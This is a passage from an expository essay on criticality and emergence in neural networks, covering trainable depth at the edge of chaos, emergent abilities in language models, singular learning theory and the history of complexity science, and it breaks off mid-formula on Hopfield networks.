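The depth scale ξ is about 9.5 layers at χ = 0.9 and 99.5 layers at χ = 0.99. The experiments covered networks of 10 to 300 layers with many different weight variances, trained to recognize handwritten digits and small photographs. Networks could be trained up to a depth of about 6ξ, which is 57 layers at χ = 0.9. This limit was similar for both datasets, two training methods and different training times. The theory predicted how the limit would vary with ξ, but the factor of 6 came from the experiments.

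Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training to reduce overfitting, was a harder test of the theory. Two identical inputs then pass through different sets of neurons and become less alike, so the network has no exact critical point. The theory therefore predicts a maximum trainable depth even for networks whose gradients keep a stable size. Dropping 1 per cent of the neurons limited training to about 100 layers, and the calculated ξ predicted which networks would train. *Dropout Universality* (2026) has since calculated how signals fade near the critical point that exists without dropout. It found different exponents for smooth activation functions such as tanh and kinked ones such as ReLU, and its results favour using most of the dropout near the input.

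Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, extended the theory to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image. An average factor of 1 was not enough for efficient training, because ordinary random weights stretch some directions and shrink others. The researchers used orthogonal weights instead, which preserve the length of every signal. Very deep networks then learned their training images perfectly but did worse on new ones as depth increased, probably because only signals spread evenly over the image survived. When the researchers also changed the filters to let all spatial patterns through, networks with 10,000 layers trained without that loss of accuracy.

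Real layers have a finite width, which shifts the boundary. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, explains this with an example. If each layer multiplies a squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the average stays the same. But 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99, so the distance shrinks in most networks while a few large values keep the average up. A typical network therefore needs a χ slightly above 1. For tanh networks with 64 neurons per layer and a bias variance of 0.05, the first-order formula predicts a σ² 0.12 higher, and simulations gave 0.14. The correction matters in deep networks. After passing back through 96 layers, the median squared gradient was 0.08 of its original size at the old boundary and 0.83 at the new one.

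*Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) suggests that critical initialisation is necessary but not sufficient for the best training. The initialisation can be less exact in networks of moderate depth, for which *If dropout limits trainable depth, does critical initialisation still matter?* (2019) describes a band of usable settings around the critical one.

### Normalization, residual connections and transformers

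Most modern networks depend less on an exact starting variance because they use normalization and residual connections. Normalization rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size, which prevents small errors in the weight variance from building up over many layers. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so a layer computes x + a·f(x) instead of f(x), where a sets the strength of the new contribution. With random weights, the average squared gradient is then multiplied by about:

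1 + a²χ

This factor cannot fall below 1, so the gradient no longer vanishes on average, but it can still explode. If a and χ are both 1, the squared gradient doubles at every layer and grows by a factor of about 10^15 over 50 layers. If a² is instead 1/50, it grows by a factor of only 2.7.

Before the work of Xiao and colleagues, extremely deep convolutional networks had been trained only with such techniques, and it was unclear whether these improved the final network or merely made training possible. The 10,000-layer experiments showed that depth alone does not make the techniques necessary, though engineers may still have reason to use them for other benefits.

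*Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) applies the same approach to transformers, including their attention layers, normalization and residual connections. It calculates how similar the representations of different tokens become from layer to layer. In one failure, rank collapse, all the tokens end up with nearly the same representation. In the other, entropy collapse, attention concentrates on very few tokens because the weights that control it start out too large. The threshold for these weights is the same at any depth, but deeper models need stronger residual connections. The theory predicts the minimum strength for each depth, so an engineer can aim for a region of workable settings instead of a thin critical line. The edge of that region may be intricate, since *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) reports fractal-like boundaries between transformers that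 train and those that do not.

Researchers could test this theory much more easily than Langton's hypothesis. An engineer chooses the weight variance, which determines χ, and the theory then predicts the depth at which training will fail. λ is just as easy to calculate, but it predicts the behaviour of a particular automaton poorly, and researchers had not agreed on what counted as complex computation. The mathematics also suits neural networks unusually well. Derrida and Pomeau had to assume that a Boolean network gets new random connections at every step, whereas each layer of an untrained neural network does have its own random weights.

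The theory's success is limited to the start of training. It explains whether a signal can get through the network, but not what the network will learn. Training can also move a network away from the critical state, as it did in Vock and Meisel's experiments.

### Claims about language models

Some recent papers make a much broader claim, that language models reason best near a critical point. Gokden (2026), in *PLDR-LLMs Reason At Self-Organized Criticality*, studied a family of language models called PLDR-LLMs and defined an "order parameter" from statistics of their internal outputs. Judged by benchmark scores, near-critical models, whose order parameter was close to zero, reasoned better than less critical ones. Gokden concludes that these statistics could be used to measure reasoning ability without any benchmark. But the correlation could also arise if better training separately raised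 the scores and lowered the order parameter. Martin and Mahoney's measure of heavy tails in network weights had a similar weakness.

*Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond* (2025) gives more direct evidence because it followed a model during training. The researchers trained the model on a single addition problem in base 7 and repeatedly tested it on 128 new ones. Accuracy on the new problems peaked around the time the model learned the training problem, then fell while its answer to that problem stayed correct. This is a striking result from one example, but ordinary overfitting produces the same rise and fall. The paper's case for a critical point relies partly on a simplified model that treats reasoning as a random walk through a network of concepts. In that model, the lengths of reasoning paths follow a power law at the transition, but a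 power law alone does not establish a critical point.

Others want to measure chaos inside language models directly. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a version of the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which nearby states of a system move apart. *Chaos in reason* (2026) sets out analogies between chaos theory and the workings of language models. The Lyapunov exponent is a reasonable quantity to study, since it is closely related to the logarithm of χ. But the weights of a trained model are no longer random, and the theory of initialization does not imply that any particular value of the exponent is best for reasoning.

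A better test would be to change one setting that moves a model towards or away from the proposed critical point, keep the data and amount of training the same, and compare the effect on reasoning with a prediction made beforehand. Schoenholz and colleagues could make such predictions for trainable depth because they knew how changing the weight variance would change ξ.

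## Emergence and sudden changes in learning

Researchers call some abilities of language models emergent because they have seemed to appear abruptly. Complexity scientists use the word more broadly, for behaviour of a whole system that is best described in different terms from its parts. For example, a gas has a temperature and a pressure, although no single molecule has either. The modern use of the idea goes back to a short essay by a physicist, which also contains one of the best arguments against a single theory of all complex systems.

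### Anderson's case for separate sciences

In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same few fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could reconstruct the rest of the world from those laws. He listed the sciences in order, from particle physics through chemistry and cell biology to the social sciences. The objects of each science obey the laws of the one before it, but each stage also needs "entirely new laws, concepts, and generalizations".

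His simplest example was the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with one nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The laws of physics do not distinguish this pyramid from its mirror image, and a molecule in an unchanging state must be equally symmetrical. Ammonia meets this requirement by turning inside out some 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does so at a tenth of that rate, and nobody has measured it happening in the still heavier phosphorus trifluoride. A sugar molecule from a living organism has about 40 atoms and always keeps the same twist. The symmetrical laws still hold for sugar, but a chemist who wants to predict anything about it has to start from its lopsided shape. Physicists call this broken symmetry. People who know the laws may also fail to see what follows from them. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity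 for 30 years before they explained it.

If cells and economies each need their own laws, a theory that covers both has to leave out most of what those laws describe. Anderson doubted that the way complexity arises in simple physical systems has a useful parallel in biology and culture. But he accepted some general theories, such as broken symmetry, which applies to crystals, magnets and superconductors. His argument is therefore much weaker against a general theory of neural networks, which resemble each other far more than a cell resembles an economy.

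Anderson was sympathetic to complexity science but worried about its ambitions. In *Is Complexity Physics?* (1991), he feared that the field might end up like general systems theory, which he considered premature and intellectually lightweight. He wrote that researchers sometimes find a concept that connects two subjects, but that they should not force such connections.

David Krakauer takes the argument further in *Unifying complexity science and machine learning* (2023). Organisms and cultures have accumulated broken symmetries over their history, and these accidents limit how much a simple mathematical theory can explain. But the process that produces such systems can still be simple. Natural selection works the same way in bacteria and mammals, and one training method can produce both a small classifier and a large language model. If Krakauer is right, we are more likely to find a theory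 of how networks learn than a theory of everything a trained network contains.

### A stricter definition of emergence

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object to calling an ability emergent merely because it is sudden or surprising. They reserve the term for cases where a coarse-grained description of the system, with far fewer variables, still predicts what it will do. These variables must "screen off" the details, meaning that also knowing the details would not improve the prediction. Fluid dynamics meets this requirement because an engineer can predict the flow of water from bulk quantities such as pressure without tracking molecules. To show that a language model's ability is emergent, researchers would have to find such variables inside the network and show that they explain the ability without reference to individual weights.

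Suddenness is neither necessary nor sufficient on this account. Fluid dynamics needs no abrupt change, while a computer program may fail completely until a programmer adds the last loop, and nobody calls the finished program emergent. Krakauer and colleagues list five signs of emergence, of which at least some should be present:

- adding more parts produces a new organization with a simpler description;
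- the system goes through a phase transition into such an organization;
- the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them;
- it discovers a small "alphabet" of elements from which it can build many patterns;
- what it learns on one task helps it with different ones.

They set a higher standard of evidence for language models than for physical systems. The order in a crystal comes from identical atoms following simple rules. Training adjusts every weight of a language model individually, using an enormous amount of text that people have already organized. An impressive ability may therefore only reflect the organization of the text, and the model's behaviour alone cannot show whether it does.

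One possible example of emergence comes from a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, although they hadn't given it one. Krakauer and colleagues consider this evidence promising but incomplete, because another study described the supposed board model as a large "bag of heuristics", and there was only weak evidence that the network used the model to choose moves.

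An advantage of the definition is that it requires what makes renormalization useful, a smaller description that still predicts. It doesn't specify how much smaller the description must be or how well it must predict, so researchers can still disagree about particular cases. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), most of the abilities that language-model researchers have called emergent remain untested by this standard.

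### Did the metric create the jumps?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected 137 examples. On three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing at any size, but a model with 540 billion parameters did better. These jumps were worrying because a dangerous ability might appear with as little warning.

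In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simpler explanation. Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and that a test counts the answer only if all L tokens are right. If errors are independent, the model's score is:

accuracy = p^L

For an answer of 30 tokens, steady progress on single tokens then looks like a sudden breakthrough:

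| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Complete answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

The first row also shows why small models can seem to lack an ability entirely. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly would usually score zero on a 100-question test.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested both effects on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly rather than in jumps, and when they added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit. For one family of models, they replaced the multiple-choice score with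 one based on the probability that the model gave to the right option, and the jumps disappeared. They also produced artificial emergent abilities in image networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

The two groups agreed more than their papers' titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already found that on six of their tasks, the loss improved steadily in small models whose accuracy was still close to chance. They pointed out that no one could predict from this the model size at which accuracy would rise. The formula above can predict that size only if errors are roughly independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they are not.

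Berti and colleagues also object that a smoother metric may measure the wrong thing. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one wrong token but is off by 7,000. Someone who needs the sum cares whether the whole answer is right, so a jump in exact accuracy can matter in practice even if it was predictable.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Some jumps in performance remain under continuous metrics. Berti and colleagues mention translation from French to English and questions about chemical elements, where performance rose sharply even when answers received partial credit. They also describe a 2024 study of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. In that study, the jumps on two exam-style tests persisted when the researchers measured the probability of the correct choice.

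The clearest case comes from a controlled experiment by Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They trained models on a mix of ordinary web text and invented biographies of hundreds of thousands of people. Models with 70 million parameters memorized almost none of the biographies when these made up a quarter or less of the training data, but began to improve steadily once the share exceeded 30 per cent. More training barely helped below the threshold. At a share of 20 per cent, accuracy stayed near zero even after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times. The jump also appeared in the loss on test biographies, so a strict accuracy metric did not cause it.

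Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by competition for limited capacity. A model of capacity M reduces its total loss most by using each extra unit of capacity wherever it helps more. If the loss on web text falls as M^(−a), one more unit reduces it by an amount proportional to M^(−a−1), which shrinks as the model grows. One more unit spent on biographies always helps equally, because all the facts are equally common. A small model therefore spends everything on web text. Once the gain there falls below the gain from biographies, further capacity goes to biographies. The gains also depend on the share r of biographies in the data, and for small r the critical share is roughly:

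r_critical ∝ M^(−(a+1))

If a is 0.35, doubling a model's capacity reduces the critical share by a factor of about 2.5. Gu and colleagues confirmed a power law of this kind for their biographies and for facts from Wikipedia. The jump is real, yet a theory can predict it, a combination that the 2022 definition of emergence excluded. Because of the jump, a small trial model can be a poor guide to what a larger one will learn from the same data.

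Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found another reason for jumps by training the same network many times with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. They trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that could not. The share of successful networks rose gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trains only one network per size will usually see something close to that most common result.

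The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. They found the same split in 80 versions of a language model with half a billion parameters, which they made by resetting its last layers and training it further on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 5 per cent exam questions nearly all versions failed, with 10 per cent they split into two groups, and with more than 20 per cent all reached at least the level of guessing. The failing versions had mainly not relearned how to give a multiple-choice answer, which makes this second experiment less impressive. Zhao and colleagues still show that a change can be abrupt in a single network and gradual in the chance of success. Developers can rarely use this for forecasting, because they can't afford to train a large model hundreds of times.

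Berti and colleagues also report a 2025 analysis by Sun and Wang that covered thousands of public language models and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. The models came from many developers, who trained them on different data. This result is compatible with the others, because an average over all the models would look smooth if each family jumped at a different size.

### Changes inside the network

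*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that anyone who sees a jump look for measures inside the network that began to change earlier. Researchers have done this most successfully for modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. A small network trained on such sums soon memorizes its training examples but keeps failing on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new sums rises quickly to almost 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

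In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network solves the problem. It represents numbers as angles and adds the angles. On a clock, nine o'clock is at 270 degrees, and adding five hours, or 150 degrees, gives 420 degrees, which after a full turn is 60 degrees, or two o'clock. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the network builds this mechanism while it still relies on memorized answers. Accuracy on new sums jumps only when the general mechanism dominates and the network discards the memorized answers, so the jump is abrupt even though the mechanism develops gradually. A few angles are also enough to predict the network's answers without a list of its weights. Krakauer and colleagues ask for this kind of evidence, although here it concerns a tiny network with a single task.

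Language models go through a comparable change when they form induction heads. An attention head is a part of a transformer that looks up information from earlier in the text. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. If "Harriet Vane" appeared earlier, it will suggest "Vane" after the next "Harriet". Researchers track the change by subtracting the model's loss on the 50th token of a text from its loss on the 500th, to measure how much the extra context helps. Barez and colleagues report that this difference shifts abruptly in the same short stretch of training when induction heads form, while the overall loss curve has only a small bump. A smooth loss curve can therefore hide sudden changes, especially if a model learns many skills at different times.

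Such mechanisms also depend on the training data and may not last, so an explanation that is correct at one point in training can be wrong later. In experiments with artificial data, transformers learned to use examples in their input only if the data contained many rare categories and items tended to recur in bursts. In some cases this ability later disappeared, even though the training loss was still falling. Some induction heads in language models turn into heads of another kind, which then account for most of the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

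*Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) links changes in performance more closely to changes inside the model. The researchers trained small transformers to complete sentences in an artificial language with a known grammar. The models' loss fell in distinct stages, beginning with one in which they used only the statistics of three neighbouring tokens. At each later stage, the researchers found a new representation of another hidden part of the grammar. Because loss is a continuous measure, the stages cannot be an artefact of pass-or-fail scoring.

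### Singular learning theory

The experiments show when a network changes from one solution to another, but a general theory should also explain why it changes. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, is the most ambitious attempt. It describes an idealized learner that assigns a probability to every possible setting of the parameters and updates these probabilities with each example, according to Bayes' rule. The probability of a region of parameter space is proportional to e^(−F), where for a large number of examples n:

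F ≈ nL + λ log n

L is the average loss of the best parameters in the region, and log is the natural logarithm. The number λ, called the local learning coefficient, measures how precisely the parameters have to be set. The region with the lowest F is the most probable.

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) defines λ by the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum, which shrinks roughly as ε^λ. With two parameters, u and v, and the loss u² + v², these settings form a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is instead (uv)², it is zero whenever either parameter is zero. The settings within ε of the minimum then form a cross-shaped region whose area shrinks more slowly as ε falls, and λ is 1/2. Neural networks have many such redundancies, because different weights can often produce the same outputs. In an ordinary statistical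 model without them, λ is half the number of parameters.

The formula for F follows from this volume. With n examples, the learner can distinguish losses that differ by about 1/n, so the volume of settings that fit about equally well is proportional to (1/n)^λ. Multiplying this volume by e^(−nL), the probability that these settings give to the data, and taking the negative logarithm gives nL + λ log n. The first term favours accuracy and the second favours simplicity. Because the first term grows faster with n, more data can make a more complex solution worthwhile.

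Suppose that a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but its λ is higher by 5. The gain from accuracy is 0.01n and the cost of complexity is 5 log n:

| Examples n | Gain from accuracy | Cost of complexity | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | Simple |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | Neither |
| 10,000 | 100 | 46.1 | Complex |

The preference switches quickly near 4,200 examples. At 3,800 examples the simple solution is about 25 times as probable as the complex one, and at 4,600 the complex one is about 46 times as probable, although neither solution changes in between. Terms the formula leaves out can move the switching point somewhat, but a smooth competition can still produce a sudden change, much as it did for the biographies.

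Researchers have confirmed this account for small models that learn by Bayesian inference. Its connection to ordinary transformer training is still a conjecture, as *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) acknowledges. That paper extends the theory to reinforcement learning, where it associates transitions with a rapid fall in regret (the gap between the reward earned and the best possible reward) and a rapid rise in the estimate of λ. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses λ to divide the training of small transformers into stages. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) derives the prediction that a training example's influence on the network's answers should peak at the transitions, which does not obviously follow from other theories.

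The main dispute is over whether the idealized learner resembles gradient descent. The learner compares all regions at once, while gradient descent follows a single path and can remain near a worse solution long after a better one exists. The formula also describes what happens as the number of examples grows, whereas in grokking only the number of training steps increases. The formula can explain why a simple general solution should beat a memorized one with equal loss, but it cannot by itself predict how long the network will take to find the general one. It also omits the learning rate, which strongly affects how sharp a solution gradient descent can settle in.

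Measuring λ is difficult too. Researchers estimate it by letting the parameters wander randomly around the trained solution. If the parameters wander too far, they reach neighbouring solutions, and if they stay too close, they miss part of the region. Barez and colleagues nevertheless describe a study in which these estimates were useful. It tracked a separate λ for each attention head in a two-layer transformer throughout training. Heads with similar jobs had similar curves, which helped to reveal a previously unknown group of heads that memorize common sequences of tokens. Researchers did not have to specify in advance what kind of head to look for, but the method requires a lot of computation, and they have so far applied it only to toy models.

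## How complexity science was organized and what it left behind

Self-organized criticality and the edge of chaos spread to several sciences before anyone had tested them carefully. The reasons were partly social. Complexity science drew heavily on physicists, relied on computer models, and never became a discipline with its own standards of evidence.

### Why physicists changed fields

*The Genealogy of Complexity* is only an outline, with arguments in note form and very little evidence. Besides the confidence in toy models that came from renormalization, Shalizi gives several practical reasons why statistical physicists moved into biology, economics and the study of social networks. Theorists in physics leave data analysis to experimentalists, so few of them learn statistics. When they moved to a new field, they no longer had experimentalists to check their models. Simulations had also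 become easy to run, and shared code helped researchers adopt each other's methods.

Another reason was a surplus of physicists. A professor who supervises one doctoral student at a time, for five years each, trains six in a 30-year career. For all of them to become professors, the number of posts would have to grow by more than 5 per cent a year. A discipline therefore has to send people into industry or find new subjects that someone will pay it to study. Shalizi argues that by the 1980s conventional statistical mechanics was running out of problems that were both interesting and solvable.

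Shalizi's explanation is plausible, but the same arithmetic applies to every discipline in every decade, and he gives no figures on physicists' careers. It also doesn't explain why statistical physicists had mostly ignored general systems theory, catastrophe theory and synergetics. The Santa Fe Institute's membership does fit his account. In *The Santa Fe Institute's Economic and Geographical Influence on the Computational Bent*, the sociologist Fabrizio Li Vigni (2025) reports that of 26 researchers and students there in 2001, 11 came from physics, eight from computer science or mathematics, and four from the life sciences.

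Shalizi has since qualified the outline. He thinks it neglects the movement's genuinely interdisciplinary work, and he now counts the study of networks as a success. He remains on the institute's external faculty and calls the institute very valuable.

### Horgan's article and the replies

In his 1995 article, Horgan questioned the field's methods as well as its definitions. Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist who had helped to found the institute, told him that many people who ran simulations suffered from a "reminiscence syndrome". As soon as a program's output looked like something in nature, they treated the program as a model of it. Cowan said the likeness was usually accidental. Random typing, which reproduces the word frequencies of real texts, shows how easily this can happen. James Crutchfield, a researcher at the institute, said that a useful theory needs mechanisms as well as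 statistics. Horgan pointed out that intelligence scores and the apparent brightness of galaxies can both follow a bell curve without having a common cause.

The article's most famous phrase came from the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith, who called artificial life "basically a fact-free science". Artificial life is the study of computer programs whose digital organisms reproduce and evolve. People later applied the phrase to the whole institute, and Maynard Smith had made a similar complaint about it in a debate with Stuart Kauffman. According to the institute's bulletin, as quoted by Harper (1996), in *economic irreducible complexity*, he said he could spend a week there without hearing a single fact, and Kauffman replied, "Now that's a fact!"

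Horgan also relied on a 1994 paper by the philosopher Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, which argued that nobody can verify a computer model of a natural system, because our knowledge of such systems is always incomplete. That objection is too broad, since it also applies to weather forecasts, which people trust because they can compare them with the weather. Cowan's complaint is stronger because it concerns models that nobody had compared with anything.

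The economist Brian Arthur blamed journalists for 90 per cent of the exaggeration. Kauffman shared some of Maynard Smith's concern and admitted that artificial life could drift into "really neat computer games". Per Bak still expected work on complex systems to turn economics and psychology into hard sciences within years.

Melanie Mitchell had already told Horgan that a unified theory would probably not be useful, and she answered him at more length in her 2009 book *Complexity: A Guided Tour*. She compared the field to the study of heat before Sadi Carnot, whose 1824 analysis of steam engines helped to found thermodynamics. On this view, complexity researchers have useful ideas but lack the right concepts. The comparison is reasonable, but we can't yet tell whether the field will ever find those concepts. A biologist who reviewed the book for Science 2.0 found that only two of its ideas,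 metabolic scaling and Robert Axelrod's work on cooperation, had been applied with any success to a real biological question, and that even these lacked rigorous experimental tests. The reviewer added that modellers had shown some 50 times that one gene network in yeast was robust, apparently without inspiring a single new experiment.

Some physicists gave up on general laws but kept studying complexity. In *Simple Lessons from Complexity*, Goldenfeld and Kadanoff (1999) concluded that there are apparently no general laws for complexity, only lessons that might carry over from one system to another. This was a notable concession from Kadanoff, whose idea of grouping sites into blocks had led to renormalization.

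Goldenfeld and Kadanoff's main example is a simple computer model of a fluid. Particles sit on a hexagonal grid and move one step at a time in one of six directions. When the particles that meet at a site have a total momentum of zero, they all turn by 60 degrees. Averaged over thousands of particles and steps, the model reproduces the flow of a real fluid because it conserves particles and momentum, acts only locally and has enough symmetry, and its other details do not matter. They warned that biology and economics might not offer such a convenient separation between small and large scales.

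They advised starting from a question and choosing the level of detail it requires: "Don't model bulldozers with quarks." They also warned against assuming that large events follow a bell curve. An event six standard deviations from the average has a probability of about one in a billion under a bell curve, but about one in 400 if probabilities fall exponentially, as they often do in turbulent systems.

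### A platform instead of a discipline

The institute's founders wanted to create a new discipline. For *Complexity sciences*, Li Vigni interviewed 115 complexity scientists in Europe and the United States and found only six who still supported that aim. He reports that the institute officially gave up the search for a general theory after Horgan's article and turned to narrower theories of subjects such as contagion, ageing and the growth of cities. Some members continued the search. Holland was still looking for general principles in 2006, and Geoffrey West called for a grand unified theory in 2014.

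A discipline sustains itself by training students for jobs that require its qualifications. Complexity science has summer schools and some master's degrees, but few doctoral programmes and no profession of its own, so researchers still depend on physics, biology or geography departments for their careers. Li Vigni therefore calls it a "scientific platform", where people from different specialties share tools, funding and prestige before returning to their own fields. Many were in a minority in those fields and gained allies through the platform. But the label could also be a liability. A German biophysicist recalled colleagues refusing to put "complexity" in a project's title because it was "too oversold".

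The platform succeeded as an organization. By 2010 there were about sixty complexity institutes worldwide, and the European Commission spent more than €100 million on the field between 2004 and 2015. But a platform is poorly suited to testing a general theory. An economist can reject a claim about markets, and a biologist can reject a claim about metabolism, without either having to decide whether the principle behind both claims is still credible. The vague definition of a complex system, which Li Vigni thinks helped hold the group together, made that decision harder.

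Money and location also affected the kind of research the institute did. Its founders hoped to raise at least $100 million, and a 1984 document set a target of $230 million, including $20 million for laboratories, offices and classrooms. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann expected experiments as well as theory. But the institute started with about $100,000 a year, and its annual budget later settled at around $12 million. When it bought a house in a residential part of Santa Fe in the 1990s, neighbours objected, and the town permitted the move on condition that it had no laboratories. The institute's vice president assured officials that its only experiments took place "on whiteboards and computers".

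Li Vigni concludes that the budget, the location and a culture rooted in physics together made complexity science computational. The budget and the culture probably mattered more than the location. The founders already wanted computers at the centre of their work, and the institute had already run without laboratories for nine years when the town banned them. Institutes with no ban also work mainly with computers. From 1996 a new president, the microbiologist Ellen Goldberg, encouraged collaboration with experimentalists, who had to do their experiments elsewhere.

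Shalizi also has a reservation about Li Vigni's research, saying that a separate paper, *Hayek at the Santa Fe Institute*, misread his outline and misrepresented his views. That paper links the institute's organization to a particular view of the economy, so his complaint does not directly affect the interviews or the archival work on the laboratories.

The institute's own assessment is far more favourable. Sabloff (2014), its president at the time, wrote that the founders had been right on all counts, and credited its scientists with foundational contributions to network theory, information theory, computational immunology and several other fields. Some of these claims are generous. Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948, and sociologists were studying networks decades before the institute was founded in 1984. Li Vigni found that the dozen or so methods complexity scientists commonly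 use all came from elsewhere, except for one strain of agent-based modelling. Holme (2024), in *Salon des refusés*, similarly complains that many of the institute's collected "foundational papers" did not lead to today's complexity science. The institute has a stronger claim to having brought these methods together and taught them to people who would not otherwise have encountered them.

### When a disease can spread through a network

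One of the most useful results from the study of networks concerns epidemics of a disease that people can catch repeatedly. Infected people recover at an average rate of once per week and infect each of their contacts at a rate λ per week. P(k) is the share of people with k contacts, and Θ is the chance that a randomly chosen contact is infected. While the disease is rare, a person with k contacts catches it at a rate λkΘ and recovers at a rate of 1, so the share of such people who are infected settles at about λkΘ.

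A random contact is not the same as a random person. Somebody with 20 contacts is on 20 people's lists, and somebody with one contact is on only one. The chance that a contact has k contacts is therefore kP(k)/⟨k⟩, where angle brackets denote an average over the population. Averaging the infected share over contacts gives:

Θ = Σ [kP(k)/⟨k⟩] · λkΘ = λΘ · ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩

The infection just sustains itself when λ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ equals 1, so the epidemic threshold is:

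λ_c = ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩

If everybody has ten contacts, the mean is 10, the mean square is 100 and the threshold is 0.1. If instead 90 per cent of people have five contacts and 10 per cent have 55, the mean is still 10, but the mean square is 325, so the threshold falls to 0.031. A disease with λ = 0.05 would die out in the first population and persist in the second.

The formula also shows whom to vaccinate. In the second population, vaccinating a random tenth raises the threshold only to 0.034. Vaccinating the tenth who have 55 contacts each removes most of ⟨k²⟩ and raises the threshold to about 0.44.

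Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani, two physicists studying computer viruses, published the threshold in this form in 2001. They pointed out that in a scale-free network with an exponent between 2 and 3, ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the network gets larger, so the threshold approaches zero. But the basic insight came from epidemiology, where Roy Anderson and Robert May had found the same dependence on the mean square in the 1980s while studying the spread of HIV. May had trained as a physicist, but Shalizi describes him as having gone "native" in ecology, unlike physicists who ignored the theories of the fields they entered. In 2002 Mark Newman, then affiliated with the Santa Fe Institute, treated diseases that leave people immune as a percolation problem and found a closely related threshold.

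This result needs only two averages, not a true power law, so it does not depend on how the dispute over scale-free networks is resolved. It is still an approximation that ignores the tendency of a person's contacts to know each other, and a well-connected person and their contacts can keep reinfecting one another even below the calculated threshold. According to Li Vigni, public health officials were at first reluctant to accept physicists as colleagues, but some physicists won them over by making successful forecasts and working with them.

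### Artificial markets

Agent-based economics, which simulates individual buyers and sellers instead of solving equations for an average one, also has roots outside the institute. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling showed, partly by moving coins around on a board, that mild preferences about one's neighbours can produce strongly segregated neighbourhoods.

The institute's own contribution was an artificial stock market, which Arthur, Holland and three colleagues developed from the late 1980s. It typically had 25 traders, each with 100 if-then rules for predicting the price. The traders acted on the rules that had recently worked best, and a genetic algorithm replaced the worst ones. When the traders revised their rules slowly, the price stayed close to the value standard theory predicts for perfectly rational investors. When they revised their rules more often, the market developed bubbles,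 crashes and clusters of large price changes.

Real markets have these features too, but Cowan's warning applies, because quite different models can reproduce them. The results also depended on the model's details. In 2002 Norman Ehrentreich found that the step that randomly altered rules was biased towards rules using more market information, which had made traders seem to rely on past price trends more than they did.

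In 2023 Sebastian Poledna and colleagues reported that an agent-based model of the Austrian economy, built from national accounts and business data, could compete with standard economic models at forecasting growth. This is more modest than the revolution in economics that Bak expected, but forecasting is a harder test than resemblance because a forecast can be checked against what happens later.

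### Spin glasses and the Hopfield network

The physics of disordered materials had the most direct influence on neural networks. In a spin glass, such as copper with a little iron mixed in, some pairs of magnetic atoms have lower energy when they point in the same direction and others when they point in opposite directions. No arrangement gives every pair its lower energy, so the material has many different low-energy states. Sam Edwards and Philip Anderson began the modern theory in 1975, and in 1979 Giorgio Parisi found how to solve its standard model.

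In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield used this idea to build a memory. Each neuron i in a Hopfield network has a state s_i of +1 or −1. To store a pattern ξ, which lists the desired state of every neuron, the network gives each pair of neurons this weight:

w_ij = ξ_i · ξ_j

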